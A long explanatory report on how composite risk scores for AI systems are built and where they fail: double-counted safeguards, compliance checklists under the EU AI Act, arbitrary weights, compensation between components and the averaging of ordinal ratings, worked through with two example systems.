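In practice, exposure and controls overlap. The Alliance lets assessors reduce the autonomy rating when a system has enforced guardrails, such as extra approval for sensitive actions, and the OCC's framework for banks uses human oversight as a factor in sorting systems into tiers. Approvals are also controls, so a composite score can count them twice. Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve large refunds from System A. An assessor raises control effectiveness from 40 to 50, which adds 3 points, and lowers raw exposure from 50 to 40, which adds another 2.5. This single safeguard raises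 the composite score from 68 to 73.5.

A company can avoid this by rating exposure as if the approvals had failed. It would then lower the rating only when the system loses an ability altogether, for example when engineers remove the refund tool.

### Counting compliance

The simplest way to score compliance status is to count the requirements that a system meets. Lee and colleagues built a Question Bank of 245 questions about responsible AI and showed how to use it to check a system against the EU AI Act. They identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, examining data for bias, keeping records, letting a person stop the system and registering it in an EU database. They then matched these requirements with questions from the bank.

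The user answers yes, no or "not applicable", and each yes earns one point. A total of 21 means full compliance. Below 21, a total at or above a threshold the user sets means partial compliance, and a total under that threshold means non-compliance.

System B's compliance score of 60 corresponds to about 13 points out of 21. The system is partially compliant if its owner sets T at 12, but non-compliant if the owner sets T at 14. With T at 1, a single yes would be enough for partial compliance. Developers of high-risk systems have to meet every requirement that applies to them, so a company with 20 of the 21 points can still be breaking the law. "Partial compliance" is best understood as a measure of progress towards legal compliance, which the system has not yet reached.

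All the questions count equally, so a system that lacked only human oversight and cybersecurity would score 19, the same as one that lacked only user instructions and an entry in the database. A manager who saw only the totals would have no reason to treat the first system as more urgent.

A "not applicable" answer earns no point, but full compliance still requires 21 points. A screener that never interacts with anyone can't earn the point for informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, so it can score at most 20 even if its owner meets every requirement that applies. Dividing the number of yes answers by the number of applicable questions would fix this, but companies would then have the same reason to exclude difficult requirements as they do under HITRUST.

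Lee and colleagues warn that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which a poor document earns the same answer as a good one. They recommend asking for evidence and measuring quality. For a version aimed at investors, they attached metrics to 42 questions, including the percentage of AI roles that a company has defined and the number of AI incidents it has reported to outsiders. A high incident count is hard to interpret, because the company may have more incidents than others or may report them more honestly.

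### Three meanings of compliance

"Compliance" can mean meeting requirements, having evidence of meeting them, or being subject to strict ones. A score that mixes up these meanings can rise when it should fall, or the reverse.

Suppose one company's recruiters check every rejection that a hiring screener proposes but keep no record of the checks, while another company has a signed oversight procedure that its recruiters ignore. An assessor who works from documents would give the point for oversight to the second company, even though only the first provides it. The law does not fully separate practice from documentation, because keeping records is itself one of the 21 requirements. The first company would therefore deserve its point for oversight but lose one for its records.

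The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that a high-risk system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. For most requirements, a company therefore still has to show compliance without relying on that presumption.

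Strict requirements usually indicate danger, because lawmakers impose them on systems that could do serious harm. A component that rises with the strictness of the rules therefore measures exposure a second time and needs the same reversal.

Differences in how strict the requirements are can distort the composite score even when a component only measures whether a system meets its own requirements. Suppose System A only has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, so a single yes gives it a compliance score of 100. System B has 21 requirements because hiring is a high-risk use, and 13 yes answers leave it near 60. Compliance then adds 15 points to System A's composite score and 9 to System B's. System B trails by three points overall, but it would lead by three without that six-point gap.

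### Compliant but dangerous, safe but non-compliant

Under *Article 82* of the EU AI Act, a national authority may find that a high-risk system "complies with this Regulation" but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk, and the operator must correct every such system it has made available in the EU.

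The provider of a hiring screener might manage risks, examine the training data, write clear instructions and include a stop button, but miss that the screener gives lower scores to people with career gaps caused by illness. The screener would still score 21 out of 21 on the Question Bank, and compliance would add the full 15 points in the basic formula.

A screener might treat applicants fairly in extensive tests even though its provider has not registered it or drawn up the EU declaration of conformity or the technical documentation. Article 83 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) lists these among the formal failures that an authority must order a provider to correct. This screener would probably get 18 points on the Question Bank, or 86 out of 100, and compliance would add 12.9 points to its composite score. The safer system would therefore score about two points lower than the dangerous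 one.

Some of these failures matter more than others. Without technical documentation, an outsider may be unable to check whether the screener is as fair as its provider believes. But a missing CE marking, the symbol declaring that a product conforms to EU rules, does not affect how the screener ranks applicants.

### The legal duties behind the score

Companies have several deadlines to prepare for, which gives them a reason to track compliance as a number. The rules most relevant to System B are the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.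 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. Until December 2027, System B's 60 measures its owner's readiness for the high-risk rules rather than any violation of them.

Illinois has gone further than other US states in requiring outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI) must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers count as large if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, and that penalties are up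 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that earlier laws relied mainly on developers' own documents and reports.

The retailer that runs System A is not a frontier developer, so it would not need such an audit. If its agent runs on a large developer's model, it could use the developer's audit as evidence, but that audit would concern the developer's compliance with Illinois law. The retailer would still have to check whether its own refund controls work.

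Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

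A score for compliance with the accord would depend heavily on who writes those internal standards. If each company writes its own, a company with lax standards could reach 100 more easily than one with stricter standards, and a customer would need to read both sets before comparing their scores.

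## Fixed weights and what they assume

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much of one component can make up for a loss in another. In the basic formula, control effectiveness has a weight of 0.30 and compliance has a weight of 0.15, so one extra point of effectiveness adds as much to the composite score as two extra points of compliance. In HITRUST's scheme, written policy has a weight of 0.15 and measurement has a weight of 0.10, so two points of policy add as much as three points of measurement.

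Suppose the owner of System B, the hiring screener, meets all the outstanding legal requirements. Its compliance score rises from 60 to 100, which adds 6 points to the composite score. Raising the effectiveness score of its safeguards from 75 to 95 would add the same 6 points. Anyone who adopts these weights is implicitly treating the two improvements as equally valuable.

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one component can substitute for the other, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli explain in *Ratings and rankings* (2011). The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, also treats such weights as trade-offs. But people who set weights usually think about importance. In one common method, experts divide 100 tokens among the components and give more to those they consider more important. It would be better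 to ask them how many points of compliance they would give up for ten points of effectiveness. An expert who answers "none" is rejecting the weighted sum, because it always allows such trade-offs.

The exchange rate also depends on how the assessor rescales the ratings. A step on a scale from 1 to 5 is worth 25 points under the usual rule but only 20 if the assessor divides by the highest rating. The step then counts for a fifth less, even though the published weight is the same.

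### Weight and influence

A component with a large weight can have little influence on the ranking. Exposure has a quarter of the weight in the basic formula, but Systems A and B both score 50 on it, so it has no effect on which ranks higher.

The same thing can happen across a whole portfolio. Suppose nearly all of a company's 200 systems score between 90 and 100 for implementation, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. Their compliance scores vary much more, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.30 × 3, or 0.9 points, for implementation and 0.15 × 20, or 3 points, for compliance. Compliance therefore affects the differences in overall scores more than three times as much as implementation does, even though it has half the weight.

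Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the three are unrelated but the variance of publications (the square of the standard deviation) is seven times that of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final score. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own formula gives one-ninth.)

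Correlation between components can distort their influence on the final score even when they all vary equally. If staff who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration each explain about 66% of the variation in the final score, while publications explain 23%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because teaching and administration largely explain the same variation. An AI risk score would have this problem if assessors rated implementation and compliance from the same documents.

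Paruolo and colleagues then measured influence in six real indices. Their measure, the main effect, is the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. In a 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher–student ratio and citations per academic each had a weight of 0.20, but their main effects were about 0.2 and 0.4. In Shanghai Jiao Tong University's ranking for the same year, academic performance adjusted for size had a weight of 0.10 and a main effect of about 0.75, while the number of published articles had a weight of 0.20 and a main effect of 0.70.

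The researchers found that, in most of the cases they studied, no set of positive weights would have given every component its stated importance, because of the correlations between components.

A company can remove differences in spread by dividing each component by its standard deviation. This leaves the correlations in place and makes every score depend on the rest of the portfolio. If the company bought fifty new systems, System A's score could change without any change to System A itself, which would be a problem for a company that releases systems scoring above a fixed cut-off.

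### How people choose weights

The OECD considers weights to be value judgements whatever method produces them. In the token method, experts make this judgement openly by dividing points among the components. The OECD advises using the method for no more than 10 to 12 components, because experts find it hard to divide points among a longer list.

Most composite indicators use equal weights. The OECD warns that this can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what the weights should be. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots stay within their permissions, recover safely from failures, cope with software upgrades, and obey and record human decisions. It combines 18 measures into four family scores and then combines those into one total, which requires 22 weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* uses equal weights, which it describes as a neutral default, and acknowledges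 that none of them has been calibrated against evidence.

The score weights the four families equally, so a measure in a small family counts for more than one in a large family. The permissions family has three measures, which each count for about 8% of the total, while the family for human oversight and record-keeping has six, which each count for about 4%. Weighting all 18 measures equally would also be "equal weighting", but permissions would then make up 17% of the total and oversight and record-keeping 33%.

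Statistical methods take the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combination of components that captures the most variation. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights do not reflect what the index is for and are hard to explain. In an AI portfolio, the method would tend to give more weight to components that rise and fall together, which they might do only because assessors rated them from the same files. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country its own weights. Used on AI systems, it could put most of System A's weight on compliance and most of System B's on effectiveness, so the two totals would not measure the same thing.

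Some people give more weight to components with more reliable data. The OECD cautions that this favours whatever is easy to measure. For an AI system, that would probably be implementation.

The remaining option is to fit the weights to outcomes by collecting component scores for many past systems, recording how much harm each system later caused, and using regression to find the weights that best predict it. Unlike the other methods, this one tests the weights against harm, but it needs a lot of data. Serious failures are rare, and systems that scored badly may never have been released, so there is no record of the harm they would have caused. Companies also tend to put the most safeguards on their most dangerous systems. An analyst who doesn't account for this could find that safeguards go with more harm and give them a negative weight.

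### CORTEX's weights and severity curve

Muhammad and colleagues did not fit CORTEX's weights to outcomes either. They describe the default weights as a balanced profile for public-facing systems that are not safety-critical, and organisations can change them. A higher CORTEX score means more risk, unlike in the basic formula.

The largest weight, 0.35, goes to severity. Each type of failure gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. It also gets an impact rating of up to 5, which is the level for physical harm or leaks of personal data. A formula converts the two ratings into a number between 0 and 1:

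**severity = 1 − e^(−k × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)**

Here e is about 2.718, and k, which is 3 by default, controls how steeply the curve rises. (The published formula omits the division by 25, but the published scores require it.)

The curve flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues say it amplifies the worst combinations of likelihood and impact. Raising the product of the two ratings from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. They suggest a higher k for fields that tolerate little risk, such as healthcare, but that would flatten the top even more and make the most serious risks harder to tell apart.

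The other 0.65 of the weight goes to five modifiers that describe the system and its setting. The table applies the paper's default values to discriminatory outcomes, the failure type with the highest severity.

| Component | Weight | Default range for general-purpose AI | Chatbot | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.35 | Calculated | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Context: how sensitive the use is | 0.15 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
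| Governance tier: how much oversight applies | 0.15 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Residual risk: what safeguards leave | 0.15 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Technical surface: how exposed or unstable the technology is | 0.10 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Environment: how widely people can reach it | 0.10 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **CORTEX score** | **1.00** | | **0.77** | **0.86** |

Scores of 0.85 or more are "critical", 0.70 to 0.84 "high", 0.50 to 0.69 "moderate", 0.30 to 0.49 "low" and anything lower "minimal". Discrimination therefore rates as "high" in a chatbot and "critical" in a recruitment tool, which seems reasonable.

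The chatbot's modifiers add about 0.44 to the score of every type of failure, however unlikely or harmless. Abuse of feedback loops has a likelihood of 0, yet it scores 0.44 and is rated low rather than minimal. The highest possible score is 0.77. With these limits, the chatbot's failures can never be rated minimal or critical, which are two of the five bands.

The modifiers also have less influence than their weights suggest, because their values cover only part of the scale. They add 0.24 more to the score for facial recognition in public places, which has the highest default values, than for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, which has the lowest. Severity has little more than half the modifiers' weight but can move the score by 0.33.

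Safeguards make very little difference to the score. They affect it mainly through residual risk, and lowering residual risk from the top of its default range to the bottom reduces the score by only 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045. Discrimination in the chatbot would score 0.785 with the weakest safeguards in that range and 0.74 with the strongest, and both count as high. By contrast, ARIA's formula multiplies by one minus the control rating, so good controls can remove most of the risk.

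The governance tier has a more basic problem. The paper assigns high values to high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, which makes sense as a sign of danger, but it also assigns 0.85 to 0.95 to "robust AI system governance across all phases", which should lower the score. A company could therefore raise its risk score by improving its governance.

Muhammad and colleagues tested how stable the scores are by running 1,000 simulations for each of ten types of failure, varying the ratings and modifiers slightly at random. The scores for discrimination varied little, with half below 0.769 and 90% below 0.783. But they kept the weights fixed and chose narrow ranges for everything else, which made stable scores likely. They also report that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03, although under their formula the score should fall by 0.0075.

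Varying the weights would not have changed the ranking of the 29 failure groups. All of them have the same values for the five modifiers in the main scorecard, so any positive weight on severity produces the same order. The paper does not compare the scores with the harm that systems later caused.

### Counting the same thing twice

When two components measure the same thing, that thing gets their combined weight. The OECD gives the example of an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The OECD does not conclude that one of them must be dropped, because judging whether two measures are redundant requires considering what each one means as well as how strongly they correlate.

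In AI risk scores, the overlap can be built into the formulas. Bello and Hastings score an organisation's governance of employees' personal AI accounts by combining risk reduction (weighted 0.40), governance alignment (0.30) and technical deployment (0.30). Technical deployment, T, is the share of seven families of security tools that the organisation uses. Governance alignment is the share of a framework's protections that the organisation can enforce, and they calculate it from T:

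governance alignment = 1 − 0.77 × (1 − 0.9T) = 0.23 + 0.693T

An organisation with no tools can enforce 23% of the protections, and one with all seven can enforce about 92%. So T enters the total once under its own name and again through alignment. If w2 is the weight on alignment and w3 the weight on deployment, T's real weight is:

w3 + 0.693 × w2 = 0.30 + 0.693 × 0.30 ≈ 0.51

This makes technical deployment the largest component, ahead of risk reduction. Deployment also affects the total a third time, because the model calculates risk reduction from the tools in use, so setting deployment's own weight to zero would not remove it from the score. Based on that published weight alone, adding one family of tools appears to change the final score by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With alignment included, the change is 0.29 points, plus the effect through risk reduction.

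Bello and Hastings varied their weights and found that the score always rose with each level of governance maturity. They acknowledge that this direction is "structurally guaranteed". Higher levels have more tools, and more tools raise all three components, so any set of positive weights would give the same result. The test was more informative about the size of the scores. Depending on the weights and one other assumption, the lowest level could score anywhere from 1.11 to 1.88 and the next from 1.63 to 2.29, so an organisation with a score of 1.7 could be at either level.

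The basic formula can double count too. Suppose the owner of System B adds a way for staff to stop the screener. This new control raises implementation, and it also raises compliance because it meets one of the 21 legal requirements in Lee and colleagues' checklist. If it is one of 20 planned controls, it adds 5 × 0.30, or 1.5 points, through implementation and about 0.7 through compliance. A designer can look for overlaps like this by choosing one improvement and checking which components it changes.

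### When the weights decide the order

Suppose the company decides that whether safeguards work matters more than whether they are installed, and moves 0.10 of the weight from implementation to effectiveness. System A's score falls to 62.5 and System B's rises to 65.5, so System B now leads by three points instead of trailing by three.

| Implementation | Effectiveness | Exposure | Compliance | System A | System B |
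|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **68** | 65 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 65.25 | 65.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 62.5 | **65.5** |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **71.25** | 63.75 |

A shift of only 0.05 produces a tie, and few experts could explain why implementation deserves 0.30 rather than 0.25. With a cut-off of 67, the company would release System A under the original weights but neither system under the 0.20 and 0.40 weights.

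The ranking is this sensitive to the weights because System A has more controls in place and better compliance, while System B's controls work better. If System B matched System A on implementation and compliance, it would rank higher with any positive weight on effectiveness.

In a well-known 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a weighted sum can predict well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. Adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often predicted outcomes such as students' later performance better than experts who judged each case as a whole. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently in their heads.

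A calculation with the basic formula supports this. If the four components varied equally across a large portfolio and were uncorrelated, scores under the original weights would have a correlation of 0.96 with scores under the 0.20 and 0.40 weights. If every pair of components had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores would be 0.99. In both cases the broad ranking would hardly change, although systems with similar scores, such as Systems A and B, could still swap places.

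Dawes's argument requires that a higher score on each component reliably goes with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other components. CORTEX's governance tier fails this condition, and so does a compliance score that rises with the strictness of the rules. The components must also be connected to the outcome. Dawes could check predictions against what happened to the students or patients, but most designers of AI risk scores have no comparable record of harm.

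The defence also works much better for sorting systems than for approving them. If the components are sound, rough weights are probably good enough for a company to find the worst 20 of its 200 systems. But a high average correlation is not enough to decide whether one system scores above or below 67, because that system may be an exception.

### Reporting sensitivity to weights

The OECD recommends uncertainty analysis, which shows how far the scores and ranks move when the designer's choices vary, and sensitivity analysis, which shows how much of that movement each choice causes. Besides changing the weights, designers can leave out a component, rescale the ratings differently, allow for errors in the data or use another formula. They usually report the results as a rank for each country with a range around it.

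Qin and colleagues advise anyone who uses their benchmark to recalculate the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flag any reversals. They did this for four robot-control programs, which they ran through 125 simulated household scenarios. Under equal weights, the program with explicit governance rules scored 0.94, one that favoured actions it could probably carry out scored 0.72, one that wrote its own code scored 0.64, and one designed only to finish the task scored 0.58. The order was the same under all three sets of weights.

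One of those sets gave extra weight to recovery from failures, which could do little to change the order because all four programs scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on it. The original advice included a set that favoured accountability, which would have been a harder test because the code-writing program scores 0.57 on it and the action-choosing one 0.50. But accountability would need about 68% of the total weight, with the rest divided equally among the other components, for the code-writing program to overtake the other. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, and the 68% threshold shows how robust more clearly than the absence of reversals in three trials does.

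The company with Systems A and B could report its results in the same way. It should agree on a plausible range of weights before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can choose a range that favours a particular system. For example, it could let the weight on implementation vary from 0.20 to 0.40 and give effectiveness the rest of their combined 0.60.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the original weights | 68 | 65 |
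| Range of scores | 62.5–73.5 | 64.5–65.5 |
| Ranks first when implementation's weight is | Above 0.25 | Below 0.25 |
| Reaches 67 when implementation's weight is | At least 0.282 | Never |

System B's score barely changes because its implementation and effectiveness scores are close, at 70 and 75, while System A's changes by 11 points because its scores are 95 and 40. Before releasing System A based on its score of 68, the company would have to defend giving a weight of at least 0.282 to having safeguards in place, and a correspondingly lower weight to whether they work.

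## When a strong component hides a weak one

System A's three-point lead depends on both the weights and the choice to add the weighted components. In a sum, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another, a property called compensation.

System A, the customer-service agent, scores 35 points lower than System B, the hiring screener, for control effectiveness. This lowers its composite score by 10.5 points relative to System B's. It gains 7.5 points by having more safeguards in place and another 6 through better compliance, so its composite score ends up three points higher. If its safeguards stopped working altogether, its composite score would fall only from 68 to 56. A manager who saw only that score could not tell System A from a system that scored 56 on every component.

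Changing the weights doesn't solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that any weighted average can hide a failure on a critical component. Under the basic formula, a system that scores 0 for effectiveness and 100 for everything else gets a composite score of 70. A system that scores 69 on all four components gets 69, so it ranks below a system whose safeguards do nothing. A larger weight on effectiveness would change these numbers, but a similar pair would exist as long as the other components had any weight.

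### The geometric mean and the minimum

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the components instead of adding them, and uses the weights as exponents:

**G = I^0.30 × E^0.30 × X^0.25 × C^0.15**

With the minimum, the composite score is the lowest component score, regardless of the weights. System A scores 40, from effectiveness, and System B scores 50, from exposure.

| Formula | System A | System B | Ranks first |
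|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 68 | 65 | System A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 62.9 | 64.2 | System B |
| Minimum | 40 | 50 | System B |

The geometric mean still lets a strong component offset a weak one, but less easily. In the weighted sum, an extra point of either effectiveness or implementation adds 0.3 points. In the geometric mean, raising System A's effectiveness from 40 to 41 adds about 0.47 points, while raising its implementation from 95 to 96 adds only 0.2.

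The geometric mean is very sensitive to changes near zero. System A would score 20.8 with an effectiveness of 1 but 0 with an effectiveness of 0. The choice of rescaling rule therefore matters much more than it does in a sum. Under the usual rule, a single lowest rating makes the whole score 0, which doesn't happen if the assessor divides by the highest rating instead. The company would also need a new cut-off, because the geometric mean is never higher than the weighted sum and both systems now score below 67.

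A weighted sum makes sense if each component removes a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others. A product makes sense if the components act together on the same harm, so that halving one halves the protection. Implementation and effectiveness combine this way, as the example of the two companies' chatbot filters showed. Halving effectiveness would therefore halve the harm that System A's controls prevent, but it would lower the geometric mean by only 19% because of the exponents.

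Taking the minimum makes sense if a single weak point is enough for harm to occur, but it discards a lot of information. System A's implementation could fall from 95 to 40 without changing its score, and System B could not raise its score by improving its safeguards, because its lowest component is exposure.

The minimum is also sensitive to rating errors. Suppose a system deserves 70 on all four components, but each rating is equally likely to be 60 or 80. Over many assessments, the ratings would still average 70, but the lowest rating would average 61.25, because at least one of the four would be 60 in 15 out of 16 assessments.

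### When one safeguard can make up for another

Letting a strong component offset a weak one is reasonable when safeguards form independent layers. Suppose System A has a filter that stops 80% of fraudulent refund requests and an approval step that stops 80% of the rest, so 4% get through (0.2 × 0.2). If the filter weakens to 60%, the company can restore the same protection by improving the approval step to 90% (0.4 × 0.1). A simple average of the two would still fall from 80 to 75, even though the same share of fraudulent requests gets through.

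The layers have to fail on different requests. If the filter and the approval step both use the same language model, a request that gets past one may well get past the other. In the worst case, the approval step would catch nothing that had passed the filter, and 20% of fraudulent requests would get through instead of 4%. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that car engineers may split a demanding safety requirement between subsystems that each meet a lower one, but the subsystems must be independent, redundant and diverse so that one cause cannot disable them all.

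The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reasons similarly about software flaws. Under its guide to prioritising them (CISA, 2022), analysts judge whether an attacker could automate an attack from start to finish. They usually answer "no" if there is one effective barrier, such as a login. But the login no longer counts as a barrier if another unpatched flaw would give the attacker a guest account.

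Letting a strong score offset a weak one is a mistake when one failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose customers can reach System A by chat or by email, and its filter stops 99% of hostile messages in chat but only 10% in email. The average is 54.5%, but an attacker who tries both will use email, where 90% of hostile messages get through. Similarly, if software that reads financial documents misreads a payment of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, reading the payee, date and reference number correctly does not reduce the overpayment.

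The components of the basic formula are poorly suited to offsetting one another. Installing more copies of an ineffective filter only extends the little protection it gives. Compliance isn't a layer of defence, since a fully documented refund agent can pay a fraudulent claim as easily as an undocumented one. Some legal requirements, such as human oversight, do reduce harm, but an assessor should already have counted that benefit under effectiveness.

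A better formula can treat interchangeable safeguards differently from essential ones, as Huang and colleagues' scheme for scoring software files does. The designer has to know which safeguards belong in which group, and that depends on how the system works and can't be determined from any set of weights.

### The ordinal-scale objection

The problem with averaging ordinal ratings affects all of these formulas too. Set out step by step, the objection is:

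1. A rating on a scale from 1 to 5 gives only an order.
2. Adding and multiplying require more than an order.
3. Composite scores add or multiply ratings.
4. The results therefore depend on numbers that someone has assigned to the levels more or less arbitrarily.

The first premise is true of most ratings, but some components are measurements, such as the share of chatbots that have a filter and the share of test attacks that the filter stops. The objection applies to those figures only if someone converts them into levels first.

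The second premise comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose classification of measurement scales Krisper summarises. Ordinal scales support only comparisons such as "higher than". Interval scales, such as temperature in Celsius, also support addition and subtraction, and ratio scales, such as weight, add multiplication and division. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of a risk-scoring method in IT security, illustrates this by replacing the numbered levels with the letters A to E. Nobody would know what B × C meant, although the equivalent 2 × 3 looks like ordinary arithmetic.

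Even a scale that runs from 0 to 100 can have unequal steps. *The use of raw scores from ordinal scales*, an editorial in a rehabilitation journal, warns that such scores can understate changes near the ends of the range and overstate those in the middle. Similarly, a five-point increase in the percentage of attacks a filter blocks reduces the number that get through by a tenth if the filter started at 50%, but by half if it started at 90%.

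Systems A and B show why the fourth premise matters. A weighted geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of their component scores. Logarithms preserve order, so if the component scores convey only order, their logarithms are just as valid. But a weighted sum of the original scores puts System A first, while a weighted sum of the logarithms puts System B first, so ordinal ratings alone cannot determine which system is safer.

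The objection applies only partly to the minimum, because finding the lowest rating requires only that ratings can be ordered. But a given rating must mean the same thing for every component. If the assessor who rated System A's effectiveness at 40 had used a more generous scale and given it 55, System A's lowest rating would have been its 50 for exposure, and the two systems would have tied.

### How much damage the arithmetic does

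In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) mathematically analyzed tables that convert frequency and severity ratings into a priority. Typical tables could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They could also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Krisper repeats an example of such a reversal from Cox's work. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leak is a medium risk because each spill is negligible, and the large one is a high risk. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

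Cox found that tables can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards tend to be rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this using a table with two levels each of frequency and severity. Two low ratings give a low risk, two high ratings give a high risk, and one of each gives a medium risk.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, and the table rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so its risk is 0.09, but the table rates it medium. Every medium hazard here is less risky than every low one, so a manager would do better by choosing between them at random than by using the table.

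That pattern is plausible because, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rare. The same is probably true of AI portfolios.

The researchers then tested the concern with data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, collected in Canada from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The "low" category included infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of about 1,000, but no real infection received a higher rating than one that carried a greater risk. To find a reversal, the researchers had to invent four infections that fitted the pattern in the data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

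Hubbard and Evans extended the criticism to scoring methods more generally in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). Hubbard, a consultant on measuring risk, had already made much of the case in a book. According to a blog post about the book, Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), about 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3s or 4s. On a scale from 0 to 100, those become 50 and 75. If the ratings were independent, nearly a third of systems with four components would get only 3s and 4s, so their composite scores would all fall between 50 and 75.

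People also disagree about what the levels mean. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, reports that people have taken "very unlikely" to mean anything from 3% to 76%. Defining levels by amounts of money helps only if the bands are narrow. BCS notes that losses of $12,000 and $95,000 count as equal on a scale whose bands each cover a tenfold range.

### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Many practitioners accept some of these criticisms but keep using ratings. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, warns that risk matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He still values them for focusing decision-makers on the highest priorities and for starting discussions, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep the tables, but use them to inform decisions, not determine them.

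Jack Jones, a critic of risk scores, also accepts ratings on simple ordinal scales but objects to multiplying them, in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*. Jones created FAIR, a method for estimating losses that competes with scoring, so he has a professional interest in criticizing it.

Like Dawes's defence of rough weights, the practitioners' reply works better for sorting a repair queue than for approving a release. A company can test its queue by renumbering the levels in a few plausible ways. If the same systems still come last, the ordinal problem hardly matters for that queue.

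### How AIVSS treats its own scores

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, makes a version of the objection in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8*. AIVSS scores security flaws in AI agents from 0 to 10. OWASP warns that the difference in harm between scores of 5 and 6 need not equal the difference between 9 and 10, and tells users not to average scores across findings. It also tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are in the "critical" band.

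OWASP's advice not to average AIVSS scores is good, but the calculation behind each score averages ordinal ratings. AIVSS raises a flaw's ordinary severity score according to ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. Assessors rate each feature 0, 0.5 or 1 for "none", "partial" or "full", and the formula adds the ten ratings and divides by ten.

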